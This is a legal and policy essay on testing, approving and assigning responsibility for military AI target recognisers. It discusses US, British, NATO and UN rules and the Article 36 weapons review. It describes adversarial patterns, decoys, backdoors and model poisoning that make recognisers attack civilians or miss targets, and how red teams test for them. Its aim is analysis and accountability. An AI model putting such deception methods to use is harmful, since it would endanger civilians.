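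The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth's AI strategy created in January 2026, can also waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The board meets monthly, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute, so the board could apparently waive testing duties that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. Federal law requires operational testing before major weapons programmes enter full production, but a cheap drone may never count as a major programme. No waiver for a target recogniser appears to be public.

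Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) also requires faster adoption of AI but sets a stricter robustness standard than the directive. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in various circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That includes encountering a truck in unfamiliar paint, even if the design requirements never mentioned paint. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods to the White House for review. It calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

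*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls the memorandum's standard precise but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. "Precise" seems too generous, because the definition doesn't state what level of performance a system must maintain. Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. He says its effect on autonomous weapons depends on what the new directive contains, which is not yet known.

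The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 also matters for testing because it anticipates less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. If software starts an attack and a person only monitors it, testers have to find out whether that person can recognise a false positive and stop the attack in time, which cannot be determined from the recogniser's error rate alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

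Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons puts pressure on reviewers. Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision and are therefore exempt from the senior review, which makes the ordinary safety and legal checks more important. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must now use earlier approvals and test results from other parts of the government where they apply, and must grant interim approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk". Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. Under a corrected version of the memo, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

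Reusing test results can save time without reducing safety. If the Army has tested a gun's software on a particular model of drone, the Navy may learn little by repeating the test. But the memo also forbids a second safety review of the same system, configuration and use case "unless a material change creates a new risk", in the words of the Pentagon press release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If attackers started using drones shaped like birds, the gun and its settings would not have changed, so a reviewer would have to argue that the new drones were a material change. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, mentions countermeasures by name.

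Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days, which is too short to arrange new outdoor trials. But the 10 days begin only when the lawyers have the necessary information. A lawyer could therefore still do a proper review by insisting on seeing tests with decoys before the period begins, but might have to explain the delay.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that practice falls short of the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. A deployer that doesn't monitor a recogniser is unlikely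 to notice that new paint has made its test results obsolete. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

### The Senate's proposals

Liang reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the directive's review process into statute, specify criteria for testing, and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it would lose any power it has to waive these duties. The bill would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, while the Pentagon is proposing to cut that office's budget. The House committee's version would mostly require the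 Pentagon to update the directive itself.

The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, this command would have its own authority to run operational tests. Its testers would understand the missions well, but they would work for the organisation that wants to field the weapons.

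None of this was law by mid-November. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the bill gave weak support to the Pentagon's planned autonomous warfare command.

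### The weapons review under Article 36

Most countries have no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but many have a treaty obligation to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a *weapons review*. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

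Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. They include Britain, Russia and Ukraine, so Russia had to review the Molniya drone with its target-selecting software. The United States has not joined, but its own policy also requires these reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that needs senior approval must have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. States do not have to publish their reviews, so the public usually can't tell what evidence the lawyers saw or whether a review took place.

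Reviewers consider the weapon's *normal expected use*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in its 1987 commentary on the protocol that a state has to assess the weapon as it expects to use it at the time of the review, but need not foresee every possible misuse. For example, a rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

Deception by an opponent is hard to classify under this distinction between normal use and misuse. The deployer isn't misusing a drone by flying it over a road where somebody has painted the trucks to fool it. Since armies have always tried to hide from their enemies, the better reading is that normal use of a target recogniser includes use against camouflage and decoys. On that reading, a reviewer who looks only at results for plainly visible vehicles is assessing conditions the weapon will seldom encounter. But the treaty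 does not specify which deceptive patterns reviewers should consider, and a state could argue that it expected only those it had already seen.

The two kinds of error are also treated differently under the law. The laws of war prohibit weapons that a force cannot direct at a specific military target. A drone that overlooks striped trucks may not be worth buying, but missing a target is not unlawful. If patterns on civilian vehicles regularly made the drone attack them, the reviewer would have to ask whether anyone could lawfully use it on a road with civilian traffic. The reviewer might restrict the drone rather than prohibit it, for example by allowing it to search only in areas without civilians.

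Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software needs legal review. A recogniser inside a missile is clearly part of the weapon. Software that puts a box around a truck on an analyst's screen causes no damage by itself, and a state could classify it as an intelligence tool that needs no review. Others argue that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and that software that helps a force decide what to attack is part of its method. This argument is persuasive where operators have little time to check the suggestions, because a false positive on the screen can then lead to an attack almost as directly as one inside a missile. A deployer that reviews only weapons could review a drone's recogniser and then use the same model in an advisory system without review.

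### British and NATO rules and the UN talks

British policy covers more kinds of software than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles apply to military AI in general, including advisory systems. They require AI to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and to perform within acceptable limits. The ministry also expects regular retesting, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. JSP 936, an internal directive of November 2024, sets out how project teams should apply these principles. The principles are less specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon, whereas Directive 3000.09 names the officials.

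NATO adopted its own AI principles in 2021. Like the American ones, they require AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This gives testers a clear task, but an opponent will try to push the system outside the conditions its developers expected. For example, a recogniser could pass every test for finding trucks by day from 300 metres without being tested on a repainted truck. The principles are also political commitments, and each member decides for itself whether a weapon is ready. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test facilities across the alliance, which could at least help members compare results.

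The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. These call for legal reviews and for risk assessments during design and testing, but set no minimum amount of testing.

In September 2026, negotiators at the talks agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). A review conference was planned for 16 to 20 November in Geneva, where governments were to consider whether existing law is enough. A definition determines which weapons a future testing rule would cover, but not how much testing they would need. It may also exclude many recognisers. Under the ICRC's definition, for example, software that only recommends targets is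 not an autonomous weapon. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter rule.

### Standards without numbers

None of these rules gives an error rate at which a recogniser passes or fails.

| Rule | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements | The error rate and the degree of confidence |
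| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | "A level of performance" outside intended conditions | Which level |
| Counter-drone memo | "Low or manageable risk" for interim approval | How low |
| Article 36 | A weapon that is lawful in its normal expected use | How often it may attack the wrong object |
| British principles | Performance within acceptable limits | The limits |
| NATO principles | Testing within defined uses | The pass mark |

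Two conscientious officials could therefore demand very different tests under the same rule and both report "sufficient confidence". One who accepts a 5% failure rate could stop after 59 trials without a failure, while one who insists on 0.1% would need about 3,000.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. That wording implies that someone was expected to set figures, but if anyone has, the figures do not appear to be public.

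There is good reason for a general rule not to set a single acceptable error rate for every weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack may accept a false alarm rate that would be intolerable in a drone flying over a town, and a rate means little without a threat model. But the officials who approve a particular drone could still write down the highest acceptable rate for each type of error, the conditions, and the skills and access of the red team. Anyone who later found a higher rate would know that the approval no longer held.

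### How much testing is enough

People who want proof of robustness before fielding can argue that a careless soldier makes individual mistakes, whereas every drone with the same software has the same weakness, and an opponent who finds it can use it against all of them. If 10,000 Hornets chose their own targets and picked a civilian vehicle once in every 200 attacks, they would attack 50 civilian vehicles. Even 300 test flights without an error would not rule out nearly 100 such attacks. A software update can't undo these attacks, and the civilians in the vehicles never agreed to the risk.

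This position is unreasonable if "proof" means showing that no pattern can deceive the recogniser, because no test can show that. The Senate draft would require only evidence that a weapon works against realistic opponents. Its supporters would still have to say what result is good enough.

Hegseth and his officials favour fielding systems faster and accepting the risk. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes barriers to testing and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument for this is serious, because soldiers can also die while a system is delayed. Suppose drones kill one soldier a month at a base, and a new defensive gun would prevent half of those deaths. If an extra year of testing prevented one accidental death but left about six soldiers to die in drone attacks that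 year, it would not be worth the wait.

Developers also learn things from use in the field that no red team would think of. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to build up autonomous forces. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The Russian stripes support their case for counting combat performance.

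But combat is a poor test unless somebody keeps the recordings and checks them for missed targets. The argument about delay is also much stronger for a gun that shoots at incoming drones over a base than for a drone that hunts vehicles on public roads. Delaying the gun endangers largely the same soldiers who would be at risk if it malfunctioned, while most of the risk from the drone's false positives falls on civilians who gain nothing from its early arrival. The counter-drone memo covers only weapons for which fast fielding is easiest to justify, but the Barrier Removal Board's power is not limited to those weapons.

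Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends banning those that target people and limiting the rest. The argument for the first ban is that a commander must judge before an attack whether it will be lawful, which requires some idea of what the weapon will hit. A good average score in earlier trials doesn't provide this if an opponent can change what the weapon hits by using a pattern nobody has tested. More testing won't fully solve the problem, because the opponent chooses the pattern after the tests are over.

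A commander can often predict a weapon's effects even when they cannot predict the recogniser's mistakes. A drone restricted to searching a small area of open sea for ten minutes can do only limited harm, however badly an opponent deceives it. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, which are easier to specify than military trucks, although a transmitter can still stand next to a home. A ban on unpredictable effects would therefore probably work mainly by limiting place, time and type of target. Somebody would also have to decide what "sufficiently" predictable means, and the ICRC gives no figure for that either.

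## When an attack is foreseeable and who answers for the harm

A strike can be unlawful even if the weapon was approved for use. Suppose an opponent's adversarial pattern causes an approved drone to hit a civilian van. The deployer may have broken the laws of war if it should have expected such a deception and could have done more to prevent the harm. The opponent may also have broken them by provoking the strike.

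### The duties in attack

In law, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Firing a missile at a truck is an attack in this sense. Painting a truck to deceive a recogniser is an evasion attack, but it may not be a legal attack, because paint hurts nobody by itself. The difference matters because whoever carries out a legal attack has these duties under Additional Protocol I:

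- Distinction: aim only at military targets, never at civilians or their property.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to check the target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Proportionality depends on foreseeability, because commanders weigh the harm they expect rather than the harm that later occurs. If tests show that a recogniser labels one civilian van in 50 as a military truck, commanders have to account for those errors when they weigh the expected harm.

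Forces must take "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on what they can foresee. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, guidance from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances. The standard changes as forces gain experience, so a check that few people would have thought of in 2015 may be an ordinary precaution today.

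An honest mistake is not always a defence. CCDCOE discusses a state that fires a missile at homes because of faulty intelligence, although it had the means to identify the target correctly. A simple error of judgement would not break the rule on precautions, but failing to make feasible checks could, even if the commander honestly believed the target was military. By the same reasoning, a deployer that trusted its recogniser in good faith but did not test it may still have to explain why.

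Whether the duty extends to protecting a weapon against deception is less certain. CCDCOE argues that feasible precautions can include securing a missile's control system against hackers, but concedes that states have not explicitly endorsed this view. Kwik quotes William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, who takes a similar position. Boothby thinks forces must do everything feasible to keep weapons robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make them strike indiscriminately. Both arguments concern cyber interference, and putting a printed sheet on a van is not hacking. But the danger to civilians is the same, so there is little reason to require precautions against only one of them.

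### Foreseeing the kind of attack and the particular pattern

A deployer can often predict the general method an opponent will use to deceive its recogniser, even if it can't predict the exact pattern. After the turtle labelled as a rifle, the tyres on bombers and the striped trucks, no deployer could plausibly claim to be surprised by the method.

Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to countermeasures that are "foreseeable and identifiable", and applies the same limit to weapons reviews. He argues that a deployer is easier to blame if it recklessly approved a model built from unsafe data than if its opponent secretly installed a backdoor despite all reasonable security. The phrase does not specify how precisely the deployer must have been able to identify the threat. If the deployer had to identify the exact pattern, it would almost never be responsible for a new one. Boothby's reference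 to kinds of interference suggests a broader test.

The broader test of foreseeability suits most precautions better, because a deployer can take them without knowing the exact pattern. The deployer can test arbitrary paint schemes, keep the drone away from civilian traffic or have an operator check each target. It needs the exact pattern only to retrain the recogniser on it or to tell operators what to look for. Not knowing the pattern therefore excuses a failure to retrain on it, but not a failure to test or to restrict use.

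Different records show what a deployer could have known:

| Evidence | The kind of attack | The particular pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shows which vehicles and coverings the recogniser has never seen | Seldom helps, unless the data include something similar |
| Test records | Show which deceptions worked and which ones nobody tried | Help if the red team tried a similar pattern |
| Public research | Shows which methods an opponent could learn | Helps if the opponent copied a published design |

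Each kind of evidence has limits. Gaps in the training data show that a recogniser may fail, but not whether it will miss trucks or report ones that aren't there. A red team's success proves that the deployer knew of the weakness, so a test record can count against the deployer as well as for it. Few physical tests have covered patterns that create false targets, so public research gives much weaker warning of them than of patterns that hide objects.

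Whether an attack was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly lawyers describe it. Almost any deployer could foresee an attempt to deceive its recogniser. Fewer could foresee a pattern that makes civilian vans look like military trucks to the recogniser, and hardly any could foresee a blue and yellow tarpaulin that does so from 40 metres. Kwik notes that no binding rule deals specifically with such patterns, so there is no agreed level of detail for describing the attack.

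### When the opponent becomes the attacker

Kwik's main question in 2024 was when using a pattern turns the opponent into the legal attacker. A sticker is not violent, so he looks at its effects. Lawyers already treat a cyber operation as an attack if it foreseeably kills or injures people or damages objects, and Kwik applies the same reasoning to patterns. The answer then depends on what the opponent wanted and knew, as Kwik sets out for five aims:

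| The opponent's aim | Example | Is using the pattern a legal attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn fire on the deployer | The deployer's drone labels its own side's tanks as enemy tanks | Yes |
| Turn fire on civilians | A sentry gun labels villagers as armed soldiers | Yes |
| Scatter fire | A drone wastes ammunition on whatever it mislabels | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide its own forces | A drone overlooks soldiers in patterned uniforms | No, though some lawyers might disagree |
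| Make the recogniser less accurate in general | The recogniser makes more errors of every sort | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |

An opponent can lawfully aim to turn the deployer's weapons on the deployer's own tanks, but it then has an attacker's duties. It must check that the false targets are military and that the harm to civilians would not be excessive. It must also reduce that harm where it can, for example by waiting until few civilians are nearby.

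*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) presents Kwik's fictional example of an attack that turns a military's guns on civilians. In an occupied town, a market vendor hands out turtle figurines, and the occupier's sentry guns kill dozens of people carrying them home. Investigators find that the other side made the figurines so that the guns would classify them as rifles. The occupier has meanwhile withdrawn all its guns, which shows what the other side could gain from such a massacre. In Kwik's view, handing out the figurines was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns, and possibly a war crime.

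An opponent that wants to scatter fire may not care what the weapon hits. Kwik compares this to false reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German aircraft to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy homes. Kwik considers such indifference no defence if harm was foreseeable. Location matters too, since a pattern that makes a drone detect tanks everywhere is much more dangerous in a town than in an empty field.

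Cases where an opponent makes a weapon less accurate in general are harder to judge. If the weapon protects convoys in a city, the opponent can expect it to mistake some civilians for attackers. But if the opponent poisons a model that the deployer may use next month in an unknown place, Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the poisoning to count as an attack.

Hiding a target from a weapon's AI usually makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers might still call this an attack if it seriously hampered the deployer's operations, but Kwik thinks the label would make little practical difference because hiding adds little risk for civilians. He limits that judgement to patterns that only hide the target. Even hiding can endanger civilians if the weapon selects its own targets, because a drone that fails to recognise a striped truck may keep searching and choose a worse target.

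If the opponent is not the attacker, it does not have to weigh proportionality, but it must still take constant care to spare civilians and may not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street. If the opponent is the attacker, the deployer must still monitor its weapons, make them resilient and intervene when they endanger civilians. One side's violation never releases the other from its duties, so both can be at fault for the same deaths.

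Kwik shifts the attacker's duties to the opponent partly because even a careful deployer often cannot detect a pattern before it takes effect. This reason is convincing for the turtles but weaker for bold stripes, which a person watching the video could see. A better reason in those cases is that the opponent knows where it has put the pattern and who is nearby. However, the opponent may know very little about the recogniser, and someone who painted arbitrary stripes on a truck probably could not predict what a drone would attack instead.

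### The Oslo Manual and the parry

The *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020) sets out rules that a group of experts agreed on but that do not bind states. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon is responsible for its later use, according to how much control they have and for how long. Hackers with only partial control are responsible if they knowingly direct the weapon at a target or category of targets they have chosen. They are also responsible if they intend it to attack civilians or strike indiscriminately.

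The manual deals separately with a hacker who foreseeably makes the other side's attacks indiscriminate, and says this hacker has probably violated the duties to take constant care and to protect civilians. Kwik reads this as leaving the attacker's duties with the deployer, and argues that they should pass to the opponent. The manual is less clear than Kwik's reading suggests, because the passage refers back to the case where the hacker intended unlawful attacks. If two sides are still fighting for control of a weapon when it crashes, the manual says it may be impossible to hold either responsible. CCDCOE is less willing to accept that outcome, and would hold a state at least partly responsible if it could predict that its interference would endanger its own civilians.

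Rule 45 was written to cover hacking, so it applies to a painted object only by analogy. The people who handed out the turtles never entered the guns' software, but they did choose a category of targets, namely anyone carrying a turtle. They influenced a gun only while it had a turtle in view, so on the manual's sliding scale they could be responsible for the shots it fired then but not for anything else it did.

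Boothby uses the word *parry* for an act that diverts violence from its intended target without choosing a new one. Kwik explains that on this view an opponent that parries does not become the attacker, because it is not using the weapon as its own. Boothby emphasises what the opponent wanted, while Kwik gives more weight to what it knew.

Suppose a pattern on a weapons depot makes a missile turn away and hit a row of houses. The opponent expected this but did not want it. The approaches lead to different answers:

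| Approach | Has the opponent carried out a legal attack? |
|---|---|
| Boothby's parry | No, because it did not choose the houses as a target |
| Oslo Manual | Unclear, because it foresaw the harm but did not intend it |
| Kwik | Yes, because the harm was foreseeable |
| CCDCOE | Yes if the houses are under the deployer's control, no if they are under the opponent's |

CCDCOE developed its answer for hacked missiles. It holds that an attack does not require a wish to cause harm and that knowingly redirecting violence can be a new attack. But an attack must be "against the adversary", so a state that diverts a missile into its own territory is not attacking anyone in the legal sense. Armies mostly protect depots on territory they hold, so the houses will usually be the opponent's own. The opponent would then have no duty of proportionality, but it would still have to protect its civilians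 and respect their right to life under human rights law. Kwik's table does not make this distinction.

Boothby returned to the subject in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He sees a strong argument for treating a side as the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against its owner. He thinks it may be difficult to say the same of a side that merely deflects a weapon, and he expects the many cases in between to be hard to classify. Most patterns fall in between, because they influence what a weapon selects without giving the opponent control of it. Boothby hopes that a newly funded research project led by Kwik will bring some clarity.

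### Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

Some deception is unlawful no matter who counts as the attacker. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*, which means betraying their trust after leading them to believe that the law protects them or someone else. For example, a soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire commits perfidy. Price (2020) traces the prohibition to 19th-century codes against treacherous killing. Camouflage and decoys are generally lawful ruses because they do not imitate a protected status, so using striped trucks is not perfidy.

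A pattern that makes a recogniser label soldiers as Red Cross staff imitates a protected status, but it may deceive only a machine. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about a similar case. Most thought it would violate the rule, while others thought that only a human's confidence could be betrayed.

In 2024 Kwik preferred the second view, reasoning that a machine only executes its program. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator called off a strike because of the false label. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, also considers belief easier to establish when a human operates the system remotely. She describes Boothby's example of an opponent who abuses a white flag to deceive a weapon programmed to hold its fire.

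Kwik has since co-written an argument for a broader view. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) propose asking whether the signal made its recipient, human or machine, act as if it had a legal duty to protect. They argue that the rule exists to keep such signals reliable, not to protect anyone's feelings of trust. This view is more persuasive because if opponents could lawfully exploit a weapon that spares people with white flags, deployers would have a reason to remove that feature, which would endanger people who are really surrendering.

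Even on the broader view, intent would be hard to prove, because an opponent usually can't see which label its pattern produces. If a recogniser has to label everyone either "soldier" or "civilian", any pattern that prevents the "soldier" label will produce the "civilian" one, even if the opponent wanted only to be overlooked. Article 37 also requires that somebody is killed, injured or captured, so soldiers who use a false label only to get away do not violate it.

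A related trick makes a recogniser detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that the deployer calls off its attack as disproportionate. The law forbids using civilians as human shields, but Kwik's first instinct is that this trick would not count as using human shields, because no real civilians are in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

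### When the harm is a genuine accident

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, defines a genuine accident as a failure that happens despite all feasible precautions, or an outcome that nobody could foresee despite due diligence or extensive technical training. Both parts depend on what people did beforehand, so under this definition a deployer cannot call deaths an accident just because nobody noticed a pattern before the strike.

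Kwik gives the example of drones that kill several civilians because the recogniser misreads traditional clothing from one angle. The testers had included typical local clothing but had not discovered the problem with that angle. Kwik regards the first such failure as a genuine accident, but he criticises a deployer that does not learn from it. Nobody in this example was trying to deceive the drones. An opponent would look for the angle that the testers had missed, so a deployer that expects deliberate deception has less excuse for testing only typical views.

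A deployer can also miss a pattern because it never looked for one or because it ignored its testers' warnings. Neither case fits Kwik's definition if a feasible test or restriction would have reduced the danger. A deployer has the strongest claim to a genuine accident if it looked hard, missed the pattern and had already limited the damage an unknown pattern could do.

A deployer can also create its own ignorance by choosing a model nobody understands. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) argues that using fully opaque AI could violate the laws of war, because its users cannot foresee or explain its behaviour well enough to carry out their duties. Applied strictly, this argument might rule out many modern recognisers, since even their developers cannot fully explain individual errors. A more workable conclusion is that the less a deployer understands its recogniser, the more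 it must rely on testing and on limits to where the weapon operates.

### Three deployers and the same pattern

In an invented case, three deployers use identical drones that find and attack military trucks without asking an operator. The opponent hands out printed tarpaulins to van drivers at a market. A tarpaulin on the roof makes the recogniser classify a civilian van as a military truck. Each deployer's drone hits one of these vans and kills the driver.

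Deployer A had run no adversarial tests. Deployer B had tested striped paint and several published patches, all designed to hide trucks, and the recogniser had found nearly every truck. Deployer C had given a red team a month to design new patterns and adapt them to the recogniser's defences. The team never found the tarpaulin's pattern, but it found another that made the recogniser label 30% of the vans carrying it as trucks. C then let its drone search only roads that C had closed to civilians. The van its drone hit had got past a roadblock.

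C's test result lets it estimate the effect of the restriction. Suppose a drone passes 40 civilian vans per flight on an open road, and one van in 20 carries an equally effective pattern. The expected number of vans that it labels as trucks is

40 × 1/20 × 0.3 = 0.6 per flight

If a civilian van appears on a closed road only once in every ten flights, the figure is

0.1 × 1/20 × 0.3 = 0.0015 per flight

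The restriction makes such errors 400 times rarer without any improvement to the recogniser.

| Deployer | What it could foresee | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | That an opponent would try to deceive the recogniser | Testing might not have revealed this pattern |
| B | The same, and that its own tests had covered only hiding | It had tested the attacks that were publicly known |
| C | That a pattern could turn vans into false targets, and roughly how often | It had reduced the danger before the strike |

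A is in the weakest position. It could have repainted and covered a few vehicles and filmed them from the air at little cost. A might point out that B's tests also missed the danger, but C's tests revealed it. A could also blame the opponent for the death. CCDCOE discusses a missile that was already heading for civilians when a hacker redirected it towards other civilians nearby, and treats the hack as the cause of the harm. That reasoning fits A's case poorly. The hacker took over the missile, whereas the tarpaulin worked only because the recogniser had a weakness that A had never looked for.

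B's case is the most open to dispute. If the law requires protection only against known kinds of interference, B can say that nobody had publicly demonstrated a pattern that makes recognition systems mistake civilian vans for trucks. Its critics can answer that the turtle showed in 2017 that patterns can create false targets. B could also have seen from its test record that it had not measured false positives, and adding some covered vans to the same flights would have cost little. The outcome depends on whether lawyers describe the foreseeable threat as any false target or only one that researchers had demonstrated on vehicles.

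C can most plausibly call the harm an accident, provided that it kept checking whether the road was closed and could call off an attack. If it sent the drone over an open road, its knowledge would count against it, because it would have expected about six false targets in every ten flights, and few military advantages could justify that.

This gives deployers a reason to avoid testing, because a deployer that never tests has no damaging record. The law reduces that incentive because a deployer's responsibility depends on what it could feasibly have found out as well as what it knew. State A therefore gains little protection from its ignorance, although its commanders may be harder to convict.

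In all three cases, the opponent's responsibility depends on its aim. If it wanted the vans hit, Kwik would call handing out the tarpaulins an attack on civilians. If it wanted only to make the drones waste ammunition, Kwik would still call it an attack on civilians when the deaths were reasonably foreseeable, but under Boothby's idea of a parry the deployer might be the only attacker.

### State responsibility and criminal liability

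A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual has committed a crime. According to Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, so A's government could not escape responsibility by saying that the software had chosen the van. No one would have to show which engineer or commander was at fault.

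The basic rules that protect civilians are obligations to the international community as a whole. Any state can therefore invoke A's responsibility, and Zigane argues that other states may respond with lawful measures, such as halting exports of autonomous weapons and their components. In practice, alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to do so.

Criminal liability requires an individual who is at fault. The Oslo Manual gives duties to everyone involved in an operation, including the operator, the commander, the people who prepared the software and those who gave legal advice. Each person's responsibility depends on their role, their rank and what they knew at the time. Negligence is likely to lead to military discipline, while gross negligence, recklessness or intent may be criminal, depending on the consequences.

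A's commander might therefore face only discipline for failing to ask about tests. If engineers had warned that the recogniser was untested and the commander had still sent the drone over a busy road, a charge of recklessness would be more plausible. The most serious crimes are harder to prove. Under Additional Protocol I, for example, launching an indiscriminate attack is a war crime only if the attacker acted wilfully and knew that it would cause excessive harm to civilians. A's government could therefore have broken the law on precautions even if none of its soldiers committed that crime.

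It may also be unclear who the perpetrator is. In Articles of War, Boothby asks whether it is the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with its AI. Boothby also asks whether criminal law can sensibly apply if one AI system deceives another and no human chooses the victim.

Since nobody can observe an opponent's intentions directly, Kwik suggests inferring them from how the countermeasure works. A backdoor gives its maker so much control over the timing and the error that the result is almost certainly deliberate. A tarpaulin is weaker evidence of intent, although it would be stronger evidence if the opponent had given tarpaulins only to civilians. Evidence may also be unavailable, because the opponent can quickly remove a pattern after a strike and either side can classify what it knows. Often only the deployer has the drone's recordings and software, and without them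 outsiders may be unable to tell an accident from negligence or a crime.

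## How earlier deployments should change later ones

Once people understand a failure that nobody could have predicted, they can foresee it happening again. Kwik therefore proposes *iterative assessment*, in which deployers keep revising both the legal review of a weapon and their decisions about when to use it as evidence from operations comes in.

In Kwik's clothing case, drones kill civilians after misreading a traditional pattern from one angle. Several platoons fly the same model of drone in one region for a month, and similar errors occur in several of them. Kwik objects that after the first deaths, nobody connects the errors and the drones stay in use for the rest of the month.

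### Why most rules would not require a new review

Rules usually require a new review when the weapon changes. For example, Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons, and Britain repeats a review when a system's use or capability changes. The clause in Directive 3000.09 is wider and also mentions surroundings and enemy countermeasures. But none of these had changed in the clothing case. The recogniser had always had the fault, and people were wearing their usual clothes. Only the deployer's knowledge had changed, a change Kwik calls an "epistemic transformation".

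The directive's clause would probably not apply either if a red team found, a year after approval, that an ordinary market tarpaulin makes the recogniser misclassify vans as trucks.

At least one country, Belgium, has a military procedure that requires another evaluation if relevant new information becomes available after the reviewers have finished. Kwik cites it in connection with weapons still in development, but the sentence he quotes has no such limit, so it would also cover weapons already deployed. Other states could adopt similar wording without negotiating a treaty, but it would help only if reviewers learned of deaths in earlier deployments.

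### A review that stays open

Kwik takes the design of his repeated review from a 2022 framework for certifying autonomous systems. He says that commercial software companies and schemes for certifying medicines already work in a similar way. The review has four features:

- *Provisional*: an approval records what the reviewers reasonably believe on the information they have, and accepts that the weapon may have hidden faults.
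- *Longitudinal*: the review continues after the weapon enters service.
- *Adaptive*: reviewers can change their assessment when new data arrive, and any new restriction takes effect without delay.
- *Proactive*: reviewers collect data from deployments instead of waiting for complaints.

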